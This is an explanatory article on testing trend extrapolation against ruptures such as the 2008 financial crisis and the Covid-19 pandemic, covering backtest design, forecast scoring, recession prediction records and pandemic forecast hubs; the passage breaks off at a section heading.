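# Testing trend extrapolation against the 2008 crisis, the 2020 pandemic and other ruptures

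## What is a backtest of a trend extrapolation?

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing the pattern of its past values. Budget offices and demographers do it routinely, and many forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence rest on it. A forecaster plots a measure of capability against time, finds that the points lie near a straight line, and extends the line five years. The usual worry is that the pattern may break. Economic history is a good place to study this because it contains some very large breaks with careful records on either side. Suppose one forecaster extends the trend in US output for some years from the end of 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis, and another does the same from the end of 2019, weeks before the pandemic. Anyone can now measure the gap between each forecast and actual output.

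A backtest makes forecasts as if from a past date, using only the information available then, and compares them with what followed. The result can be hard to interpret because it may depend on which years are compared. The White House's *The Big Beat* (2024), a post celebrating that summer's growth figures, plotted actual output against a 2019 forecast by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress. The forecast missed the 2020 recession altogether, so it was badly wrong that year, but from mid-2021 output ran above it, and a few years later its main fault was that it had been too low. CBO's economists use models and judgement as well as past growth, so theirs was not a pure extrapolation, but a pure one poses the same problem.

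### Drawing the line

The simplest extrapolation is linear and adds the same amount every year. Quantities such as output or population tend to grow by percentages instead, and for these the usual choice is a log-linear trend, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster fits

ln y(t) = a + b·t + error

to the observations from t = 1 to t = T, and forecasts the value h periods later as

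ŷ(T + h) = exp(a + b·(T + h)).

The slope b is the growth rate in logarithmic form. For an index growing 2% a year it is ln 1.02, or about 0.0198.

A close relative is the random walk with drift. It starts from the latest observation and adds the average past change once for every period ahead:

ln ŷ(T + h) = ln y(T) + h·(ln y(T) − ln y(1)) / (T − 1).

The drift forecast extends a straight line drawn through the first and last points, so it always starts from the latest value. A fitted trend runs through the middle of the data and may pass some way above or below that value. The two forecasts are nearly the same in calm times but can be far apart after a rupture, meaning an abrupt departure from the earlier path that is large compared with the usual fluctuations.

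### Running the test

An analyst might test ten-year forecasts on annual data from 1960 to 2024. The analyst first chooses a forecast origin, the last year of data the forecast can use, such as 1990. They fit a line to the data up to 1990, extend it to 2000 (a horizon of ten years), and record the error against the true figure. They then repeat this for each origin from 1991 to 2014, the last with a known outcome ten years on, which gives 25 forecast errors in total. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) describes the procedure as mimicking what a forecaster would have done in real time.

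Moving the origin matters because the result from a single origin depends a lot on luck. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that a poor model can beat a better one merely because an outlier or a shift in level falls in the test period. The length of the test period can also decide the result. According to CBO (2025), federal revenues in 2018 and 2019 were 99.8% and 99.2% of what CBO had projected in April 2018, so the projection looks very accurate over those two years, but a test one year longer would include the pandemic. Rolling the origin forward averages over such accidents only partly, because ten of the 25 origins in the example, 1998 to 2007, have the same 2008 crisis in their forecast decade.

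The tester must also choose how much of the past to use. An expanding window keeps all the data from the start and grows with each new origin. A rolling window has a fixed length, say twenty years, and drops the oldest year whenever it takes in a new one. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) recommends expanding windows for short series, where each observation matters more. After a rupture, a rolling window has the advantage of eventually dropping all the pre-rupture data. Tashman, who reviewed the design of such tests, found that researchers had not formally analysed choices of this sort, which made studies of forecast accuracy hard to replicate and compare.

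Hiding the later figures is complicated because statistical agencies also revise the earlier ones. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated that output fell at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. A month later, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter 2008 (preliminary)* (2009) put the fall at 6.2%. The estimate had reached 6.8% before a later BEA revision raised it to 8.9%, and the same revision raised the total fall over the recession from 4.1% to 5.1%. A backtest with an origin in early 2009 that uses today's figures therefore includes information about the severity of the recession that forecasters didn't have at the time.

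The remedy is to use real-time data, the figures as they stood at the forecast origin. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) describes a collection of such data for the United States. It has a snapshot for every quarter from November 1965, each containing the data an analyst would have had in the middle of that quarter. In *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, Stark and Croushore (2002) found that forecast errors can look deceptively small when the latest figures are used instead of real-time ones.

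Revised data are one form of leakage, the use of information from after the forecast origin. Leakage can also come from steps that seem harmless. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated a random walk, a series whose next change is pure chance, so no method can truly beat a forecast of "no change". They then split the series into fast and slow components and gave these to a machine-learning model. When they did the splitting separately at each origin, the model's typical error was 5.65, against 3.46 for "no change". When they split the whole series once, before withholding the later data, the error fell to 3.12, and the model appeared to beat "no change" because the slow components contained information from later values. Leakage can also be subtler, since someone who designs a method today knows that 2008 happened and may choose the window length that copes with it best.

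### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast's error is hard to judge on its own, so it is usually compared with the error of a naive benchmark, a very simple forecast that a method must beat to show any skill. The most common benchmark is "no change", which predicts that the latest value will continue. Hewamalage and colleagues compared it with Autoformer, a complex neural network for long-range forecasting, by rerunning the network on a set of daily exchange rates that its developers had used to demonstrate it. "No change" did better at every horizon they tried. At 720 days, its average absolute error was 0.694, against 0.963 for Autoformer.

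Forecasters often summarize many errors in one number with the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average of the squared errors.

RMSE = √[ (1/n) · Σ (y − ŷ)² ]

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If 24 errors of 1% sit beside a single error of 10%, the RMSE is 2.2%, more than twice what it would be without the outlier. So in a backtest that spans a crisis, the RMSE may mostly reflect the errors from that crisis. The plain mean error keeps the signs, so it can hide large errors that cancel each other. Rossi gives the example of a forecaster who always predicts a country's average growth rate. Outcomes above the forecast in booms cancel outcomes below it in recessions, so the forecast looks unbiased even though it misses both.

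Many forecasts also come with a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. A 90% interval should have coverage near 90%, but this average can also hide misses concentrated in a crisis. If four of 40 quarterly outcomes fall outside the interval, coverage is exactly 90%, even if all four misses occurred in a single recession year, when a reliable interval was most needed. Rossi found a similar pattern in the ranges that US professional forecasters gave for output growth, which generally contained the outcome in normal times but were too optimistic in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09.

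### Three kinds of rupture

A rupture's effect on a trend forecast depends on what the series does afterwards. If an index has grown by exactly 2% a year for decades and stands at 100 at the forecast origin, extending the trend gives 121.9 ten years later. The trend could instead break in one of three ways.

In a transient shock, the index drops 5% below its old path in the first year and returns to it by the end of the second. In a level shift, the index makes the same drop, then grows at 2% a year again but stays 5% below that path. In a slope change, growth slows to 1% a year from then on, with no initial drop. The table compares the outcome in year ten with the original forecast and with two forecasts made one year after the rupture from the latest twenty annual figures.

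| Rupture | Index in year 10 | Outcome against the original trend | Against a log-linear trend refitted in year 1 | Against a random walk with drift from year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient shock | 121.9 | on the line | 1.6% above | 7.9% above |
| Level shift | 115.8 | 5.0% below | 3.5% below | 2.5% above |
| Slope change | 110.5 | 9.4% below | 9.1% below | 8.1% below |

The slope change eventually causes the largest forecast errors, but after one year the index is only 1% below the old line, a gap that most forecasters would put down to noise. The horizon of a backtest therefore matters. Over the first five years, the original trend has an RMSE of about 5% under the level shift and 3.2% under the slope change, so the slope change appears to be the milder rupture. Over ten years the figures are 5% and 5.9%, so the slope change appears to be the more severe one.

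Whether the outcome falls inside a prediction interval also depends on the horizon. Suppose that yearly growth had usually strayed from 2% by about one percentage point. A standard 95% interval around the line is then roughly 2% either side after one year, and widens with the square root of the horizon to about 6% after ten. Under the level shift, the outcome is outside the interval for about six years and then falls back inside, even though the forecast has not improved. Under the slope change, the outcome starts inside the interval and leaves it in about the fourth year.

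The two refitted forecasts show a different difficulty. One year after the rupture, the transient shock and the level shift have produced identical data, so no method that uses only the series can distinguish them. The random walk with drift projects forward from the latest value, which treats the drop as permanent. It is more accurate than the fitted trend if the drop is permanent and much less accurate if it is temporary. Forecasters who use robust methods, which adapt quickly after a break, accept that risk deliberately.

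People who ask whether a trend "survived" 2008 or 2020 may have any of three things in mind, and the answers need not agree.

They may mean that the forecast predicted the rupture. A pure extrapolation can hardly ever do this except by luck, because it uses only past values of the series, and all three lines in the example fail to do it. Forecasters who have other information can miss a rupture too. In June 2008, when output had already peaked, the staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, forecast growth of 1.0% for that year and 2.4% for 2009. The later published figures, given in the Federal Reserve's *Forecasts of Economic Activity in the Great Recession, Accessible Data* (2015), are −2.8% and −0.2%. A good backtest offers little assurance here either. Hewamalage and colleagues note that if neither the fitting period nor the test period contains a level shift, no evaluation scheme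 will show how badly a future one would hurt the forecast.

Or they may mean that the method recovered quickly, so that forecasts made soon after the rupture were about as accurate as before. Testing this requires later forecast origins, and the result depends on the method. Under the level shift, a random walk with drift from year one misses the figure for year two by only 0.3%, while the refitted log-linear trend is still 4% too high.

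In the remaining sense, a trend survives if the original line was right about the long run. The line was right under the transient shock and plainly wrong under the slope change. Whether it survives a level shift that leaves a permanent 5% shortfall depends on what the forecast is for. Someone using the line to predict when the index will reach 120 would have expected to wait a little over nine years. The level shift adds 2.6 years to that wait, and the slope change adds about nine. The delay from a level shift is roughly the size of the drop divided by the growth rate, so the same 5% loss would delay a quantity that doubles every year by only about four weeks. Halving the logarithmic growth rate, however, doubles the wait no matter how fast the quantity was growing before.

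## Did forecasters see the recessions of 2008 and 2020 coming?

Professional forecasters have mostly failed to see recessions coming, even though they, unlike a trend line, can take account of house prices, bank lending and the news. A year ahead, their forecasts for recession years have looked almost exactly like their forecasts for other years.

### The record in 63 countries

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts of annual output growth for 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies from 1992 to 2014. Its private-sector forecasts come from Consensus Economics, a firm that regularly polls analysts in each country from January of the year before the forecast year to December of the forecast year. The study uses the analysts' average forecast, called the "consensus". It counts any calendar year in which output fell as a recession, for a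 total of 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. In the table, a recession counts as foreseen if the consensus was for output to fall, and the error is actual growth minus forecast growth, in percentage points.

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | Mean error in recession years | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | −5.85 | 8 |
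| October of the year before | 14 | −4.82 | 18 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | −2.01 | 27 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | −0.41 | 33 |

The forecasts became accurate only near the end of the year. In October of the recession year, the consensus forecast was still for growth in 35 of the 153 cases. False alarms were much rarer than misses, and many of the later ones were trivial, with a forecast just below zero and an outcome just above it.

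Someone who never predicted a recession would have been right in 1,153 of the 1,306 country-years. The consensus forecast in April of the year before was right in 1,150, because it correctly predicted only five recessions and raised eight false alarms.

The consensus did so poorly because it was nearly the same whether or not a recession was coming. At the start of the year before a recession, the average forecast was about 3% growth for advanced economies and 4.5% for emerging ones, close to the usual initial forecast for any year. Extending each country's average growth would have given much the same numbers, so at this horizon expert judgement was little different from extrapolation. Analysts later moved away from the trend, lowering their forecasts between April and October of that year in 134 of the 153 cases, so most had noticed that something was wrong. But the typical error shrank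 by only about one percentage point, and it needed to shrink by nearly six for the forecasts to be accurate.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as badly as the private analysts. In forecasts made in April of the year before each recession, the IMF missed 147 of the 153 recessions and the private analysts missed 148.

An and colleagues don't claim to know why forecasters miss recessions. Forecasters may lack the information, or they may lack the incentive, since wrongly calling a recession can hurt their reputation more than rightly calling one helps it. They may also be slow to change their minds. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference, so the misses do not come only from hard-to-predict crises. Forecasters also missed booms, meaning years when growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Even in December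 of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues take this as some support for the view that forecasters lacked information, because a fear of wrongly predicting a recession would not obviously explain why they missed booms.

Forecasters almost entirely missed the global crisis. In their 2014 VoxEU column *There will be growth in the spring*, Ahir and Loungani counted 62 national recessions in 2008 and 2009, using a wider set of countries. As of September of the year before each recession, the consensus forecast had predicted none of them. In September 2009, when the scale of the crisis was clear, the consensus predicted recessions in eight countries for 2010, and three of those happened. The five successful early predictions in the larger study all date from 2008 or later, so they almost certainly came after the crisis had put forecasters on alert.

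Judging forecasters by their central forecasts may be too harsh, because a forecaster who sees a 30% chance of recession should still publish a central forecast of growth. A fairer test is whether the stated probability of a recession rises beforehand. Since 1968, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of US forecasters, has asked for the probability that output will fall. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) examined the answers up to 2019 and found that the average probability given four quarters ahead was virtually useless for telling quarters of decline from the rest. The survey's growth forecasts have a similar record. *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) found that those made three quarters ahead explained only 4% to 5% of the variation in US growth.

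### A six-standard-deviation error

In October 2007, research staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York expected the US economy to grow 2.6% in 2008. *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011), published by the bank, measures that forecast against the errors that public and private forecasters made from 1986 to 2006. Those errors implied a 70% chance that growth would be within 1.3 points of the forecast, between 1.3% and 3.9%. When Potter wrote, growth in 2008 was estimated at −3.3%, 5.9 points below the forecast.

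Some of that gap reflects revised data. Replying to readers, Potter noted that the first estimate for 2008 was only mildly negative, and that the forecast would look less bad against it. Part of the error, then, was in judging what had already happened. The staff of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington had the same difficulty. In December 2008, with much of the year's spending data already published, they still put the fall in output for the year at about 0.5%. That was less than a fifth of the later estimate, based on figures in Sahm (2015), *Forecasts of Economic Activity in the Great Recession*.

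Unemployment is a cleaner test because statisticians barely revise it. In April 2008 the New York staff forecast the unemployment rate for the end of 2009, and past errors implied a 70% chance of being within 0.7 points. The actual rate was 4.4 points higher than forecast, equivalent to more than six million more people out of work. Potter writes that this would be a six-standard-deviation error under the "erroneous assumption" that the 70% band came from a normal distribution.

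In a normal distribution, 70% of outcomes lie within about 1.04 standard deviations of the centre. A 70% band of 0.7 points implies a standard deviation of 0.7/1.04, or about 0.67 points, so an error of 4.4 points is more than six standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, errors of six standard deviations or more, in either direction, occur about once in 500 million forecasts.

That number isn't credible. The band shows how far the middle 70% of errors strayed during two calm decades, but not how large the other 30% can get. The normal curve fills that gap by assuming that errors become rare extremely fast as they get larger. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped and can fit the same band, but it has much heavier tails. If it is scaled so that 70% of errors fall within 0.7 points, a miss of 4.4 points or more occurs about once in 230 forecasts.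 Twenty years of quarterly forecasts number only 80, so the calm period gave forecasters little basis for choosing between one in 230 and one in 500 million.

The New York staff drew up explicit odds for bad outcomes rather than relying on a normal curve, and they thought throughout that the risks lay on the downside. Even so, they did not put the chance of a recession as deep as the one under way above 15% until autumn 2008. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, pointed out that US share prices had fallen about as far as share prices had in countries that later had depressions. Taking this into account raised the estimated chance to about 50%. Potter lists several specific mistakes, including too little attention to new kinds of mortgage finance, but thinks the biggest failure was the complacency that a long stable period had produced.

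### Learning from calm decades

The Great Moderation was a period of unusual economic stability that began around 1984, and the Great Recession was the downturn of 2007–09. In *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, Ng and Tambalotti (2012) tried to measure how much the Great Moderation had made a downturn like the Great Recession seem less likely. They used data ending in 2007 to forecast 2008 and 2009 with a standard model of the kind central banks use, in which random shocks continually disturb the economy.

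They ran the model twice. In the first run, they estimated everything from the calm years of 1984 to 2007. In the second, they kept the same estimates of how the economy responds to a shock but measured the typical size of the shocks from data going back to 1954.

With calm-period shocks, growth fell outside the model's 95% range for about a year, and the chance of a fall as deep as the actual one was much less than one in 20. With shocks measured since 1954, growth stayed inside the 95% range, though at its lower edge in 2009. Ng and Tambalotti give no exact odds for this case. If growth is equally likely to land above or below the range, the chance of it falling to the lower edge or beyond is about one in 40 in any given quarter, so the recession was still unlikely but plausible.

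Both runs gave about the same central forecast, which was very far from what happened. The longer history didn't help the model predict the recession, but it did give a more realistic estimate of how wrong the forecast might be. It also widened the forecast ranges in every quiet year. These results depend on the starting date, which Ng and Tambalotti chose after the crisis. Someone in 2007 who believed that better monetary policy had tamed the business cycle could have made a respectable case for discarding the data from before 1984.

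### February 2020

Economists had even less warning of the pandemic recession. *Tentative Stabilization, Sluggish Recovery?* (Gopinath, 2020) reported that on 20 January 2020 the IMF expected world growth to rise from 2.9% in 2019 to 3.3% in 2020. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), released in February, 37 US forecasters raised their growth forecast for the year from 1.8% to 2.0%. They expected 3.5% unemployment in the second quarter and put the chance that output would fall that quarter at 14.9%, down from 20.8% three months earlier.

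US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020. By May, panelists in the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) expected output to shrink at an annual rate of 32.2% that quarter.

Once it began, the 2020 recession was much easier to recognise than the one in 2008. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee sets the official dates of US recessions, took until December 2008 to announce that a recession had begun that January. In 2020 it took three months to make the same announcement.

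A few economists had predicted a recession in 2020. Econbrowser's *If a Recession Shows Up in 2020, Who Will Have Predicted It?* describes a *Wall Street Journal* survey from February 2019 in which two economists forecast slightly negative US growth for 2020, and most of those who gave a date for the next recession chose that year. These forecasts had nothing to do with a virus, but a test that checks only the date would still count them as correct.

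### The term spread

Statistical models appear to have a better record than the surveys, mostly because of one variable, the term spread. This is the interest rate on long-term government bonds minus the rate on short-term ones, often the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate. The spread is normally positive, but it turns negative, or "inverts", when investors expect the central bank to cut short-term rates, which it tends to do when the economy weakens. According to the Canadian bank BMO, an inversion came before all seven US recessions from 1969 to the eve of the pandemic, by an average of 12 months.

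Chung (2023), in *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession*, tested how well such data could have predicted the two most recent recessions. Chung gave several models 25 economic and financial series, including the term spread, and used real-time data to make forecasts from November 2006 to October 2021. The basic model is a logit, which turns a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability p of recession:

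ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

With so many predictors and so few past recessions, an ordinary logit can fit the past almost perfectly by fitting coincidences. A penalised logit makes this less likely by choosing the weights that maximise the fit to past data minus a penalty for large weights. In the "ridge" version, the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights, or λ·Σβ². A larger λ pushes the weights closer to zero. Chung set λ using past data only.

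The penalty made a big difference. The ridge model, forecasting one month ahead, flagged 17 of the 18 months of the Great Recession but neither of the two months of the Covid-19 recession. The published hit rates imply 10 false alarms in the 160 months without a recession. LASSO, a related model that can drop predictors altogether, was the best at twelve months ahead. It caught 13 of the 20 recession months and raised 24 false alarms. The term spread was the only predictor it used consistently at that distance.

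These scores count months, though, and most of the months in a long recession come after it has begun. Flagging October 2008 one month ahead is useful, but it isn't predicting the start of the recession. Pike and Vazquez-Grande (2019), in *Out-of-Sample Performance of Recession Probability Models*, tested early warning separately from detection. They scored models by the chance that a randomly chosen month before or during a recession received a higher probability than a randomly chosen safe month, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. At predicting whether the economy would be in recession at some point in the next year, the term spread scored 0.70 and a measure of investor sentiment in the corporate bond market scored 0.78. When they left out months in which a recession was already under way, the term spread rose to 0.93 and the sentiment measure dropped to 0.59. The sentiment measure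 had partly been detecting recessions already under way, whereas the term spread does seem to give early warning.

### Does a model built afterwards count as a forecast?

Chung's test is more careful than many backtests because it re-estimates the models every month and uses past data to set the probability at which a model declares a recession. But Chung designed it about 15 years after the recession it catches, drawing on other recent studies to choose predictors. The test also compares five kinds of model, while a forecaster in 2006 would have had to pick one, and the choice mattered a great deal. At three months ahead, the ridge model scored 0.93 on the scale that Pike and Vazquez-Grande used, while the ordinary logit, a natural choice at the time, scored 0.52.

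The term spread is less open to this complaint, because economists had published evidence for it by 1998. A more telling test is therefore the output, at the time, of models built before the crisis. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, recounts several cases from a 2011 review by the economist James Hamilton. The recession probability from a term-spread model published in 2006 peaked at 50% in April 2007, an ambiguous warning eight months before the downturn. The probability then fell steadily and stood at 0.1% on 20 August 2008, when the recession was more than seven months old and its worst phase was about to start. Two other models, which look for a switch between growth and recession in the current data, signalled the recession only in January 2009, a month after the official announcement.

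Forecasts made at the time had a much weaker record on the 2008 recession than those reconstructed afterwards, but reconstructed forecasts can fail too. *Understanding the Great Recession Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) used a machine-learning method and data on debt to predict US growth four quarters ahead. It predicted several quarters of growth below 1% but no recession.

The term spread's apparent success in 2020 is harder to accept. The yield curve inverted in 2019, and that September the New York Fed's model put the chance of recession in August 2020 at 37.9%. Jones, in *Despite Yield-Curve Inversions, Recession Appears A Long Way Off*, noted that this was above the average of 31.7% before the previous three downturns. On 30 January 2020 the journalist Sherman (2020) wrote in *As the yield curve slips towards inversion, the recession warning light blinks* that the recession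 signalled in 2019 "never came, of course". A recession began weeks later and was officially over by August. Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes the blog Econbrowser, suggested that the 2019 inversion might have been a false positive without the pandemic.

Bond prices in mid-2019 could hardly have contained information about a virus that nobody had yet identified. A modeller could now add a count of news reports about new diseases to Chung's 25 predictors, and the model might then detect the 2020 recession, but few people would call the result a forecast because the new predictor would have been chosen with hindsight.

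One partial safeguard is to choose a model's settings using early data and then leave them unchanged. Billakanti and Shin did this in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) for a method that replaces each indicator with a yes-or-no signal of unusual weakness. They chose the weakness threshold using data from before 1990, then tested the method on the following 35 years. However, they already knew about 2008 when they devised the method, and the 36 recession months in their test come from only four recessions.

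Recession warnings published before the outcome is known provide the cleanest test. The yield curve inverted again in 2022, and BMO estimated from the usual lags that a recession would start by April 2024 at the latest, but none came. Liberty Street Economics' *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025) describes two models based on interest rates. In April 2025 the simpler model gave a 51% chance of a recession starting within a year, and the fuller one gave 75%, down from 83% about eighteen months earlier. The NBER's dates up to August 2026 include no recession after 2020. If the fuller model's odds were right and its 83% and 75% warnings were independent, both would fail only about 4% of the time. Because both warnings came from the same model and much the same inversion, the evidence against the model is weaker than that, but its odds now look too high.

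Michaillat searched 95,832 ways of combining unemployment and job vacancies for rules that would have detected every past recession with no false alarms. In a simulated run through history, the rule the search selected in 1995 detected the recessions of 2001, 2008 and 2020 before the NBER announced them. It then wrongly signalled a recession during the labour-market slowdown of 2023–24.

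## How well did extrapolated curves predict Covid-19 cases and deaths?

Recessions are so rare that a forecasting method may be tested on only two or three before its users replace it. The Covid-19 pandemic provides much more evidence, with new figures every day and several turning points in under two years. It is also a harder test, because cases can double in days in an unchecked epidemic, while economic output grows by a few percent a year.

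### Small errors, large misses

Early in an epidemic, each infected person infects about the same number of others, so cases grow almost exponentially. If daily cases double every D days, they multiply by 2^(t/D) over t days. The table starts from 1,000 cases a day.

| Doubling time | Daily cases after four weeks | The same, if growth stops after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 645,000 | 25,400 |
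| 4 days | 128,000 | 11,300 |
| 5 days | 48,500 | 7,000 |
| 7 days | 16,000 | 4,000 |

If cases double every five days, a forecaster who assumes they double every four will be 2.6 times too high after four weeks. A forecaster who has the doubling time right but doesn't foresee growth stopping after two weeks will be about seven times too high at four weeks.

In late March 2020, the physician Ezekiel Emanuel predicted that US cases would double every four days and reach 100 million within four weeks. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) cite this as one of the pandemic's bad forecasts in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. Seven doublings in four weeks would multiply cases by 128, so the prediction implies about 780,000 cases at the start. If cases had doubled every week instead, the same start would have led to 12.5 million.

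The simplest epidemic model shows why growth stops. The number of infectious people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = (β·s − γ)·I

where β is the rate at which an infectious person would infect others if nobody were immune, s is the share of people still susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover. Growth is exponential only while the bracket stays constant. Suppose people are infectious for five days on average, so γ is 0.2, and cases double every four days. The bracket is then (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, which makes β·s 0.373. If people halve their contacts, β·s drops to 0.187 and the epidemic begins to shrink. Immunity lowers s, and a new variant can raise β. Past case counts give little warning of any of these changes.

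### Three ways to draw the curve

Some forecasters assumed a shape for the whole wave and fitted it to the deaths so far. The best-known model of this kind came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and it featured in White House press conferences. It assumed that cumulative deaths per head would follow

D(t) = (p/2)·[1 + erf(a·(t − m))]

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from statistics, p is the final death rate, m is the date of the peak and a sets the steepness. Daily deaths then form a bell curve, so they have to fall as fast as they rose and can't rise again. While deaths are still climbing, a low early peak and a high late one can fit the data almost equally well. The modellers therefore relied heavily on Wuhan, where the wave was nearly over, to estimate the effect of social distancing.

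In late March 2020 the model predicted 81,114 US deaths over the next four months, with a 95% interval of 38,242 to 162,106. It also predicted that deaths would drop below ten a day around the start of June. The predicted total was fairly good, since the count on 23 June was about 116,400, well inside the interval. But deaths fell far more slowly than predicted, and Ioannidis and colleagues put the number on 1 June at 731. A review from Johns Hopkins, *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, noted that the method had trouble representing slow declines and resurgences.

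The model also did badly one day ahead. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared its next-day forecasts for each state with reported deaths. Between 30 March and 2 April, reported deaths fell outside the 95% interval in 51% to 76% of states, when this should have happened in about 5%. For 1 April, the intervals forecast three days ahead contained the reported deaths in more states than those forecast the day before. Forecasts were mostly too high on 30 March and mostly too low on 31 March, so some of the errors probably came from erratic reporting.

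IHME revised the model in April, and coverage rose to between 74% and 100%. Marchant and colleagues found that the central forecasts had not improved and that wider intervals probably explained the gain. A major revision in early May narrowed the intervals again, and next-day coverage dropped to 45%. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, IHME used pure curve fitting only until 29 April, then combined it with a model of infection.

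Mechanistic models of infection extend the equation for dI/dt. Many add a group of people who have caught the virus but can't yet pass it on. A modeller can represent a lockdown by lowering β, which a fitted curve does not allow so directly, but still has to guess when the lockdown will come and how well people will comply. *State-level tracking of COVID-19 in the United States* compared a mechanistic model of US deaths with a log-linear trend fitted to the previous 31 days. In three-week forecasts, the mechanistic model did worse than the trend when the forecast started on 1 May 2020, better when it started on 15 May and about the same when it started on 1 June. The mechanistic model therefore had no consistent advantage over the simple trend, though three start dates in one month are too few to settle much.

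Other forecasters tried to predict only the next few days and re-estimated the trend whenever new data arrived. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, did this for global cases, on the stated assumption that the disease would keep following its past pattern. They used exponential smoothing, which updates its estimate of the current level as

new level = α·(latest figure) + (1 − α)·(previous forecast)

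and can update the trend in the same way. A high α makes the forecast react quickly to a turn, and also to a reporting error.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020) used a more elaborate method, which split each daily series into a trend and a remainder. To estimate the trend, they fitted many straight segments to moving windows of data, used an algorithm to select the segments that mattered, and averaged the results. They then forecast the trend and the remainder separately and added the two forecasts. They expected to miss turning points but to recover quickly in later forecasts, as robust forecasts are meant to. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Short-term forecasting of the coronavirus pandemic*, stress that the method needs no assumptions about how the virus spreads or whether policies work.

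The group compared its forecasts with those of IHME and Los Alamos National Laboratory, and found that its forecasts of deaths did very well early in the pandemic, when little was known about the virus. Its forecasts of cases were about average. It failed to predict that vaccination would slow UK deaths in 2021, because the earlier death figures did not reflect the vaccine's effect.

### Deaths, one to four weeks ahead

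The best evidence comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up in April 2020. Teams submitted forecasts every week, before anyone knew the outcomes, so later data could not leak into the forecasts as it can in a backtest.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. One was the naive benchmark, which predicted that deaths would stay at the latest week's figure and based its intervals on past weekly changes. Another, an ensemble, combined the submitted forecasts.

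They used the weighted interval score, in which lower is better. For an interval meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the basic score is

width of the interval + (2/α)·(distance by which the outcome falls outside it)

For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40. If a team gives a range of 80 to 120 deaths and 130 people die, it scores 40 for the width of the range plus 40 × 10 for missing by 10 deaths, a total of 440. A range of 60 to 140 would have scored 80. The full measure is a weighted average of such scores over several intervals, plus a term for the error of the central forecast, so it penalises both wide ranges and narrow ones that miss.

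Of the 27 other models, 18 beat the "no change" benchmark, four of them by 8% or less. The ensemble did best, with an error 39% below the benchmark's. The best individual models included both mechanistic and mostly statistical ones. IHME had by then switched to a mechanistic model. Its error was 21% below the benchmark's, but its 95% intervals contained the outcome only 59% of the time.

Forecasts became less accurate at longer horizons, but their advantage over a "no change" benchmark grew. At one week, the benchmark's average score was 35.8 and only 11 models beat it, the best with 24.9. At four weeks, the benchmark's score had almost doubled to 70.1 and 19 models beat it, the best with 39.9. Deaths seldom change much in one week, so "no change" is hard to beat at that horizon. Over four weeks the direction of the trend matters more, and most models predicted it with some success. The ensemble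 beat the benchmark at four weeks throughout the study, and did worse than it at one week only three times.

Few teams forecast further ahead. Two made 20-week forecasts for all 50 states, and their average error was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week. Most of the increase came from outcomes above the forecast, because the models did not allow enough for new waves.

Most teams were also overconfident. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, but coverage for individual models ranged from 31% to 93%. Coverage for the "no change" benchmark was 88%, and only three models did better. The benchmark's central forecast was crude, but its intervals were based on how much deaths had changed from week to week.

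The averages also don't show how the forecasts did when the trend turned. In four waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time in North Dakota and Florida. The intervals were reliable in Louisiana and Michigan, but they were very wide.

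Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on such periods, because a model that predicted a dramatic turn every week would score well and its false alarms would not count. The same problem arises with recession models that people remember for the one downturn they predicted.

### Cases were much harder

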